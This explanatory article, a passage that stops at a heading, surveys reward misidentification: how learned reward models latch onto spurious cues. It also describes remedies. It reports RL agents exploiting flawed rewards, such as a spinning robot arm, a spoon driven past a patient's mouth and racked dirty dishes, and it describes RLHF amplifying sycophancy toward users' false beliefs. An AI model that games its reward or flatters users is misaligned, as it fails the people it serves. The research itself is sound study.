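# Reward misidentification and spurious features in learned reward functions

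## How reward functions are learned and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that sets the reward by assigning a number to what the agent does or brings about. This rule is easy to write down for chess but not for driving politely or answering a question well, so developers often fit the reward function to data instead. The data can be people's judgments of which of two attempts is better, or recordings of someone doing the task properly. A reward function learned this way is called a reward model. Sometimes a reward model fits its data for the wrong reason, and an agent that maximizes it then does the task badly. Researchers call this reward misidentification, or causal reward confusion.

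Reward misidentification can occur with only two features. Suppose developers want a kitchen robot to wash dishes, and let x = 1 when a dish is clean and z = 1 when it is on the drying rack. In their recordings, every clean dish is on the rack and every dirty one is in the sink, so x and z always agree. If they fit a reward r = w₁x + w₂z to these recordings, the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. Weights of (1, 0) reward only cleaning, weights of (0, 1) reward only racking, and weights of (½, ½) split the reward equally between the two, but all three fit every recording equally well. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish between them, and neither would a test on recordings held back from training.

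The three rewards give a dirty dish on the rack scores of 0, 1 and ½ respectively. The learning method determines which reward the developers get. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, it changes them by the same amount at every step and reaches (½, ½). The robot can then get half the reward by putting a dish on the rack without washing it.

Real data usually contain some exceptions, but a few do not help much. If one recording in a hundred shows a dish in the "wrong" place, a reward that depends only on the rack can be wrong only on comparisons that include such a recording, which are about two in a hundred. Its test accuracy would still be about 98%. The rack is a spurious cue because it correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not determine it.

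### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines in the standard way. A state s describes the situation at one moment. In each state the agent takes an action a, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s′. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition from one state to the next.

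A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. For short tasks, many authors leave out the discount, and r(τ) below stands for the undiscounted total reward of a trajectory.

### Learning from preferences and from demonstrations

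Most people find it easier to judge which of two attempts is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley-Terry model turns such judgments into a reward. It assumes that a person who compares trajectories A and B prefers B with probability

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(τ_B)) / (exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B))).

Equal totals give even odds. A lead of one point gives B a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. To train a reward model, developers collect many labeled pairs and adjust the model's parameters until the product of these probabilities over all the pairs, the likelihood, is as large as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the total of every trajectory leaves the fit unchanged. The errors of the people who label the pairs turn out to be useful, too. Skalse and colleagues show that under this model noisy comparisons carry more information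 than flawless ones, because the frequency of the errors reveals how far apart two trajectories are, whereas flawless answers reveal only their order. (That result leans heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form, as the same researchers point out.)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring a reward from demonstrated behavior, on the assumption that the demonstrator acted optimally or nearly so. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as another likelihood problem. They model a trajectory's probability as proportional to its probability under the dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its discounted reward, and look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Because probabilities must sum to one, the reward has to score the demonstrations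 above the other trajectories the agent could have taken. Their algorithm therefore trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of the current policy, extracts a reward from the classifier, and improves the policy on that reward, which makes the next round of classification harder. Even so, many rewards can explain the same optimal policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal.

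### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Some of this looseness is harmless. Two rewards can differ on almost every transition and still call for the same behavior, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of one such difference. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

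R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of state and γ is the discount factor. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along the trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step subtracts the same amount once discounted. Later steps cancel in the same way. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did afterwards.

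Designers originally wanted shaping to give hints to a slow learner, but hints that aren't based on potentials can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and collects 100 at a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a cyclist who goes forward and back again gains a point each time and has no reason to reach the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road fix this, because a step back now forfeits the 3 points added for the step forward, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the hints. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a bicycle-riding agent, rewarded for driving toward its goal and never punished for driving away, drove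 in circles around its starting point. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, only potential-based terms are sure to preserve the optimal policy.

No amount of the usual kinds of data can remove the ambiguity that shaping creates in a learned reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each data source would determine if the data were infinite. Noisy comparisons between complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping (with the same potential at every starting state) and arbitrary values on transitions the agent can never reach. Demonstrations from an expert who makes the same kind of noisy errors also leave the shaping undetermined. Comparisons that include fragments of trajectories, down to single transitions, would determine it, but they require people to judge isolated moments out of context. The ambiguity matters only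 when the dynamics change, since every candidate reward has the same optimal policy under the original dynamics. A reward that depends only on states and actions can have the old consequences of each action built into its values, so Fu and colleagues look for disentangled rewards, which keep the right optimal policy under a whole set of dynamics.

The dish rack ambiguity is different from potential shaping. No choice of Φ can turn a reward for racking into a reward for washing, and the two rewards have different optimal policies even in the kitchen where the recordings were made. The infinite-data results of Skalse and colleagues do not show that this ambiguity is unavoidable, because they assume that every possible trajectory appears repeatedly in the comparisons. A robot can put a dirty dish on a rack, but no recording shows this. More data will not remove potential shaping, and in a fixed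 environment nobody needs it to. With correlated features, however, the choice between candidate rewards determines whether the task gets done, and a few of the right recordings could settle that choice if someone knows which ones to make.

### Reward misidentification

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) defines reward misidentification as a failure in which a learned reward has low test error, yet a policy optimized against it with reinforcement learning performs poorly under the true reward. Both conditions are necessary, because if the test error were high, developers would already know that the reward model was bad.

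Their account of the causes begins with a causal diagram. Some features determine the true reward. Others, which they call nuisance variables, don't affect it but may correlate with the features that do, either because both have a common cause or because of how someone collected the data. People's labels depend on the true reward and also on their own biases and mistakes. Some of the features that matter may be missing from the model's input, so it has to rely on proxies. A learned reward can also go wrong by using the right variable in the wrong form. In one simulation, a feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head because the learned reward tracked the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance.

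A poor policy does not necessarily mean the learned reward is wrong, since reinforcement learning often fails for other reasons. To distinguish between these causes, Tien and colleagues use the learned reward to score both the trained policy and a second policy trained on the true reward. If the second policy scores higher, the optimizer failed to find a better policy under the learned reward. If the poor policy scores higher, the optimization worked and the learned reward is at fault.

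### What optimization does to the data

A reward with 98% accuracy can still do much harm, because the 98% is an average over a particular set of trajectories, and training a policy changes which trajectories the reward has to score. At first, the kitchen robot produces trajectories much like the recordings. Then, on some attempt, it racks a dish without washing it and receives a good score, and the next update makes that behavior more likely. After enough updates, most of its trajectories end with dirty dishes on the rack, a situation the test set never contained.

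A reward model may score some behaviors too high and others too low, so that its errors cancel out on average, but a policy optimized for high scores moves toward the behaviors scored too high. Tien and colleagues found this general pattern in their experiments. Optimization drove the policy away from the reward model's training data and into regions where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

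Developers commonly restrain this drift with a penalty. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under the initial policy and π(τ) its probability under the new one. In place of the expected reward alone, training maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)). It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as the new policy gives more probability to trajectories that were rare under the old one. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the optimal language model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest score, which would happen even if the reward were perfect.

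With the penalty, the best policy has a closed form:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

The distribution above, π*, multiplies each trajectory's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves for whole trajectories that π* maximizes the objective J(π). Solving the definition of π* for the reward gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so J(π) is largest there.

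What happens to a whole class of outcomes, say all the trajectories that end with a dirty dish on the rack, follows directly. Its share gets multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) within the class and divided by the average over all trajectories. When optimization is gentle, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the multiplier comes to roughly

1 + (mean reward of the class − mean reward of all trajectories)/β.

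So, to first order, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the population mean. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to predict which mistakes a robot will pick up in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) had already derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Agreement becomes more frequent if agreeing answers score higher on average, under the initial model, than correcting ones. The paper also proves a counterpart for best-of-N selection, in which the system draws N answers and returns the highest-scoring one, without any retraining.

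The population mean is a low threshold when most attempts fail. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts, 15% are lookalike failures, which resemble success, and 65% are plain failures. If the reward model gives 0.9 to a success, 0.8 to a lookalike failure and 0.1 to a plain failure, the population mean is 0.365, and both successes and lookalike failures score well above it.

| Outcome | Reward | Start | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
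|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 20% | 26% | 44% | 61% | 78% |
| Lookalike failure | 0.8 | 15% | 18% | 27% | 31% | 22% |
| Plain failure | 0.1 | 65% | 56% | 29% | 8% | under 1% |

At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.20 × e^1.8 = 1.21 for success, 0.15 × e^1.6 = 0.74 for the lookalike failure and 0.65 × e^0.2 = 0.79 for plain failure. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the table. The share of successes more than doubles and the share of lookalike failures nearly doubles, while the share of plain failures falls. Yet the reward model would score perfectly on an accuracy test, because it ranks every success above every failure, and anyone monitoring training would see the success rate rise.

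Stronger optimization eventually favors success, because 0.9 is more than 0.8, but the gap is so small that the lookalike's share, after peaking at about 31%, falls below its original 15% only once β is under 0.07. If the lookalike scored 0.9 and success 0.8, gentle optimization would look much the same. At β = 0.5, success would still rise, to 37%. But at β = 0.1 the lookalike would make up 67% of the attempts, and at β = 0.05 success would be down to 15%, lower than where it began. Luo and colleagues describe these as two regimes of a single process. The decline in true performance that people usually associate with an over-optimized reward occurs in the strong-optimization regime, when a failure has the highest score.

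The calculation gives each class a single score, but real scores vary within a class, and Shapira and colleagues note that a few rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of change once optimization is strong enough. The closed form also assumes that training can reweight trajectories freely, which is not quite possible for a robot in an environment with random dynamics. Finally, the formula gives zero probability at any β to outcomes that the initial policy never produces, while actual training can produce new behavior. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat the formula as only a first-order description of full fine-tuning.

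In all these cases, the policy learns to do exactly what its reward function rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies a different failure, in which a policy learns a wrong goal from correct feedback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin but learns to go to the end of the level. The reward function would still give that behavior a low score if someone used it to evaluate the agent, whereas a misidentified reward function gives the bad behavior a high score.

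## Simulated assistive robots trained from preferences

Tien and colleagues were the first to systematically study reward misidentification in rewards learned from preferences. Earlier evidence was mostly anecdotal and came from Atari games, simple robot navigation and text summarization. They began with simulated robots under favorable conditions: tens of thousands of comparisons, no labeling mistakes, and a reward model whose inputs included everything the true reward depends on. The learned rewards still produced poor policies on all three main tasks.

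### High accuracy, poor policies

In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a specific spot on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with a reward function, which served as the true reward. Reacher's is the simplest. At every step, the arm loses points for the distance between its fingertip and the target and for the torque it applies.

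Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, from none to all in steps of 20%, to record 324 trajectories of varying quality. They paired each trajectory with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward instead of human labelers to mark the better one in each pair. They fitted a small neural network to these labels with the Bradley-Terry model to learn a reward, then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps. For comparison, they trained a second policy for just as long on the true reward. They averaged the policy results over three runs with different random seeds and measured test accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new trajectories.

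| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

In each pair of numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward. In every task, the first policy performed poorly but scored higher than the second under the learned reward, which rules out a failure of reinforcement learning to optimize that reward.

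This check can also show that the reward model is not at fault. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, the policy trained on the learned reward did badly too, with a true return of 1,237 against 3,447 for a better policy. But the reward learned from the largest dataset scored the first policy at only 191 and the better one at 816. The learned reward was roughly right, and reinforcement learning had failed to find a good policy for it. Tien and colleagues think the reward was learned well because the task is simple. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

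The test accuracies are less impressive than they look. If the six noise levels were equally common, about 84% of the training pairs compared trajectories with different amounts of random action, and a model could rank most of those pairs correctly from almost any sign of skilled movement. The data contained good and clumsy attempts at the task, but no skilled attempts at anything else. More data of this kind gave mixed results. In Feeding, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

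### What each learned reward tracked

To find out which inputs mattered, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input at each moment of a trajectory. A positive gradient means that raising the input raises the reward.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. High-reward states in the training data had a slight bias toward high angular velocity, so the learned reward increased slightly with velocity. This hardly affects the ranking of ordinary trajectories, but a spinning arm reaches velocities far beyond those in the training data, where the velocity term outweighs the distance to the target. The learned reward correctly ranked a successful reach above a folded arm that was not spinning, so testing it on such arms would have missed the problem.

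The Feeding reward tracked the signed distance to the mouth because nearly all training trajectories approached from the front, where the signed and absolute distance shrink together. The learned reward's gradient stayed nearly constant, whereas a correct reward's gradient would change sign at the mouth, so that going past it lowers the reward.

The Itch Scratching reward had the same error involving signed distance, and it also put weight on the commands to the last two joints of the arm. The robot held its tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in circles. Optimizing the learned reward produced this flailing even though the reward had correctly ranked a different kind of flailing below scratching.

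### Changing one factor at a time

Reacher's inputs include joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates, none of which the true reward uses. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misused input was the difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, which the true reward depends on and which therefore could not be removed without changing the task.

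A larger reward network was not a dependable fix either. It brought steady gains only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance first rose with network size and then dropped below that of the smallest network. (EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions, favored the larger or the smaller network depending on whether the states came from the training data or from the trained policy.)

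They also simulated four kinds of imperfect labeler. One chose between trajectories with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one, one gave less weight to earlier moments, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got worse. Reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. The Bradley-Terry labeler mislabeled fewer than 3% of the pairs, but this was enough to make the policies worse, and adding more comparisons from the same labeler seemed to increase the harm.

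This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than flawless ones, because their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons covering every possible trajectory. The robots' training data met neither condition. With limited data, label noise makes the network more likely to fit patterns unrelated to the task.

Hiding relevant inputs did the most harm. When the reward model in one version of Feeding could not observe what happened to the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The robot could therefore feed someone without this information, but the reward model needed it to evaluate whether the person had been fed. The 97.3% success rate is far above the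 60.3% in the main experiment, probably because this comparison used a larger network. In Feeding, then, the right combination of data and network capacity mostly solved the problem.

In Itch Scratching, the robot earns its scratching reward only if the tool touches the target, the point of contact has moved far enough since the last touch, and the force stays below a limit. Each input matters only in combination with the others. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks, perfect labels, no distractors and full information about every relevant quantity, but the learned reward still failed. Its gradients hardly changed over a trajectory, as if each input affected the reward in the same way whatever the context. Performance rose sharply when they added a yes-or-no input, "scratched", that marked a successful scratch. This fix requires someone to define a scratch and program a detector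 for it, which is much of what reward learning is meant to avoid, although people can also teach such a feature by example.

Two more general remedies failed. One was to penalize the policy for leaving the training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from the states and actions that a policy visited, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, and performance got worse. The classifier was itself learned and stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the policy could move to states where both the classifier's estimate and the reward were wrong. The usual penalty for language models avoids this problem because it compares the new policy with the initial one, and both policies' probabilities can be computed exactly.

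The other was to collect preferences on the policy's own behavior. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeled each one against the others and against the older data, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that new comparisons alone may not correct the reward.

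### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied the same gap mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They call it error-regret mismatch, which occurs when a reward model has low error on its data distribution but the policy that is best under the model has high regret. Lukas (2025), the paper's first author, presents the definitions and theorems in a summary post with the same title.

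Let D be the distribution of state-action pairs on which a model R̂ of the true reward R is trained and tested. The test error is the average of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| over D, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest values of R. Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy π instead of the best one, here rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

Reg(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

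where J(π) is the expected true return of π and the maximum and minimum run over all policies. A distribution D is safe for an error ε and a regret L if every reward model with test error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

There is a positive result. If D gives some probability to every state-action pair, then D is safe once ε is small enough, because an error that shrinks toward zero forces R̂ toward R everywhere. Lukas states how small is small enough:

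ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range of J / range of R) · min D(s, a) · L.

The range of J is the gap between the best and worst policies' returns, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest pair in the data. No condition of this form could be weaker by more than a factor of √2. The range of J is at most the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the right-hand side is at most min D(s, a) · L/√2. With a million equally common state-action pairs and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the test error would have to be below about seven millionths of one percent. Any unevenness in the data makes the requirement stricter.

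For a fixed error, the result is negative. D is unsafe if there is a bad policy with regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that equals R everywhere except on those pairs, where it can be set to the maximum of R. The error on each pair is then at most the range of R, and since these pairs make up less than ε of the data, the average error is below ε. Under this model, the bad policy gets the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it. In the kitchen example from the introduction, the bad policy racks dirty dishes, and in Reacher it spins.

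Better data collection cannot always prevent this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them visit any of the same state-action pairs, their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a share of at most ε. Every possible data distribution is then unsafe. Lukas argues that this may apply to chatbots, because a harmful answer can be written in a great many styles, and each style can be the basis of a separate bad policy. His example is an answer to a dangerous question with a cat emoji in place of every space.

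Regularization, a penalty for departing from a reference policy, changes the result less than one might hope. If the data cover every pair and the error is small enough, the regularized policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference policy, though the improvement may be slight. This guarantee requires that the reference policy was not already optimal for the penalized true reward. At a fixed error ε, D is still unsafe if some deterministic policy is as bad as possible under the true reward and the pairs it visits make up no more than ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C depends on the task, the penalty and the tolerated regret. With a penalty, R̂ must overrate the bad behavior by more to make it worthwhile, so the behavior has to be rarer in the data for the average error to stay within ε.

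The theorems are worst-case results. They prove that some reward model with low error leads to disaster, not that gradient descent would find it, and Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests. The robot experiments supply some of the missing evidence, since ordinary training on ordinary data produced such rewards. The theorems' error measure is also stricter than the test accuracy in the robot experiments, which only counts correct rankings. Fluri and colleagues show that common training objectives, including those based on preferences, stay small whenever this error measure is small, so the negative results apply to preference learning too.

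### Choosing better comparisons

If the problem is that some behavior is rare in the data, developers could look for comparisons that separate the cue from the goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this called Confusing Minigrid, made up of six small grid worlds that each contain a planted spurious cue. In three of them, the agent has to walk to a goal square while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still, so on trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop, still water coincides with success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, there is a 90% chance in training that the goal is in a particular place or that the object to fetch is yellow, and the test environments break this pattern.

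Their remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), keeps a ranked list of trajectories. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. IMPEC samples several candidate rewards from this distribution and picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking would reveal most about which candidates are right. A person then compares it with a few trajectories near its predicted place until its position is clear. The remaining comparisons follow by transitivity, without asking the person. For example, if the new trajectory beats the third on the list, it also beats the fourth and fifth.

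Chen and colleagues gave every method 300 questions on four tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The baseline used randomly chosen pairs. Two existing methods chose individual pairs actively, one by information gain and the other by how much an answer would shrink the set of plausible rewards (volume removal). The table shows the average true return and standard deviation over five runs, and the p-value for IMPEC doing better than the baseline.

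| Task | Baseline | IMPEC | Information gain | Volume removal | p-value, IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 14.7 ± 8.4 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 4.1 ± 6.0 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 1.5 | 0.26 |
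| Go to Door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.7 | 0.37 |

IMPEC has the highest average on five of the six tasks, but the evidence is weak, as its designers acknowledge. Only one p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a standard correction for testing six tasks would raise it to 0.06. The spreads are large because runs either learn the right goal or miss it completely, so the number of failures is more informative than the average. In a follow-up with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the baseline six times (p = 0.08). A version without the ranked list, which selects comparisons by information gain alone, also failed six times, so choosing uncertain comparisons did not by itself reduce failures in this test.

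Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, offer an explanation, though for image classifiers rather than reward models. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish water birds from land birds, and most of its training photographs show each bird against its usual background. The classifier learns to rely on the background, so it confidently labels a water bird photographed on land as a land bird. A method that selects images for labeling only where the classifier is uncertain never selects that photograph. It selects images near the classifier's current boundary, many of which are already classified correctly. Similarly, a reward model that relied entirely on the drying rack would have low uncertainty about a dirty dish in the rack. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose averaging the uncertainty over all the images from one source, such as a camera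 or a region, and requesting labels for images from the most uncertain sources. This helps only if the sources differ in how strongly the cue correlates with the label.

Other recent methods use some knowledge of the features to choose the questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a robot that has learned to carry a mug from demonstrations by someone who paid attention to the laptop but little to the distance from a bystander. An earlier method of theirs sorts candidate features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps its estimate for the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. Almost all its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain produces pairs of trajectories that differ in exactly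 those features.

In simulation, this beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 participants, both the new starting estimate and a sentence telling people which feature to attend to improved the learned reward. However, the study supplied the correct sorting of the features, and in simulation, wrongly marking a well-taught feature as neglected erased what the demonstrations had taught about it. When people were told to look at one feature, their answers also contained nothing about how to weigh it against the others. The list of features must also include the right feature in the right form. Merker and colleagues use a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and one that included the signed distance to the mouth, but not the absolute distance, would still send a feeding robot's spoon past the mouth.

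When developers already know the spurious cue, they can build comparisons that isolate it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, do this for language models with ties, pairs of answers that are equally good and differ only in the cue. For the kitchen robot, a tie would be a dirty dish on the rack and a dirty dish in the sink. Training counts each as the winner half the time, so if m is the difference between their learned rewards, the loss is

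−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

This loss is lowest at m = 0, when location makes no difference to the reward. Its slope is ½ tanh(m/2), so training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally, and it reduces reliance on the cue more strongly as the difference in scores grows. Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest differences, and prove that under a simplified model of the data this is the best choice when only the scores are known. In their experiments, the chosen ties reduced reliance on the cue about as much as a larger number of random ones. The method needs someone to name the cue and a way to change it without changing anything else.

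People can also say why they prefer one trajectory. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm manipulate the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. With camera images as input, a standard reward model for picking up the larger cube ranked 83% of ordinary test pairs correctly. After the colors were swapped, it ranked only 17% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to reward picking up the red cube.

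Their method, ReCouPLe, converts a stated reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space where the model represents trajectories. It splits each trajectory's reward into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference. A stricter version also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories to be equal, so that color cannot contribute to the choice. This version correctly ranked 71% of the color-swapped pairs for picking up when trained on two tasks together, and 96% when trained on four. Part of the gain came from the mix of tasks, since the larger cube was red in some and blue in others. Even without reasons, a standard model trained on all four tasks reached 53%.

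Reasons also made additional comparisons more useful. In a version with numerical inputs instead of images, Hwang and colleagues increased the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. The standard models improved only marginally on the swapped colors, whereas ReCouPLe reached 91% on picking up. In Confusing Minigrid, however, the baseline became as consistent as IMPEC once it had 1,500 random comparisons. The trajectories in Confusing Minigrid included some exceptions to the planted cue, while the cubes' colors had no exceptions within a task. The reasons in the cube experiments came from a script and were always correct, and Hwang and colleagues caution that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect.

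## Length, format and flattery in language-model reward models

Every written answer has a length, a layout and a tone, and a reward model for text can use any of them to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers usually build such a model from a language model that can already follow instructions. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small added layer, the reward head, turns the representation into a score. Developers then train both parts on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as for robot trajectories. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that the representation already encodes features irrelevant to people's preferences, so the reward can easily depend on them.

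Developers can use the finished reward model to train the language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also use it for best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers without changing the language model.

Best-of-N selects strongly for answers that the reward model scores highly. If a fraction U of the language model's answers score no higher than a given answer, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N·Uᴺ⁻¹, a formula that follows from a theorem by Shapira and colleagues. With N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, but one at the 90th percentile becomes a twelfth as likely. Features that are common among the top few percent of answers therefore become common in the output, whether or not they make an answer better.

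### Long answers

Human raters tend to favor longer answers, partly because they look more detailed. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer answer wins in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting words. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, list reports from 2020 to 2026 of reward models favoring length. Singhal and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 and tried to fix it by subtracting points for length during training.

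Newer reward models' scores can be less correlated with answer length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited an older reward model based on the DeBERTa language model and four recent ones, including the leader on the benchmark RewardBench2. On that benchmark's answers, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for the benchmark leader. Squaring these correlations gives a rough measure of how much of the variation in ranking can be accounted for by length, about 37% for the DeBERTa model and 7% for the leader.

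A correlation like this doesn't show that length itself is the cause, since longer answers may also be better. Fein and colleagues therefore took school math problems and had a language model write a correct answer, an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words. If length had no influence, a reward model would score the correct answer above the incorrect one as often with padding as without. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several of the recent models were instead more likely to score a correct answer below the incorrect one when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

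### Format and confidence

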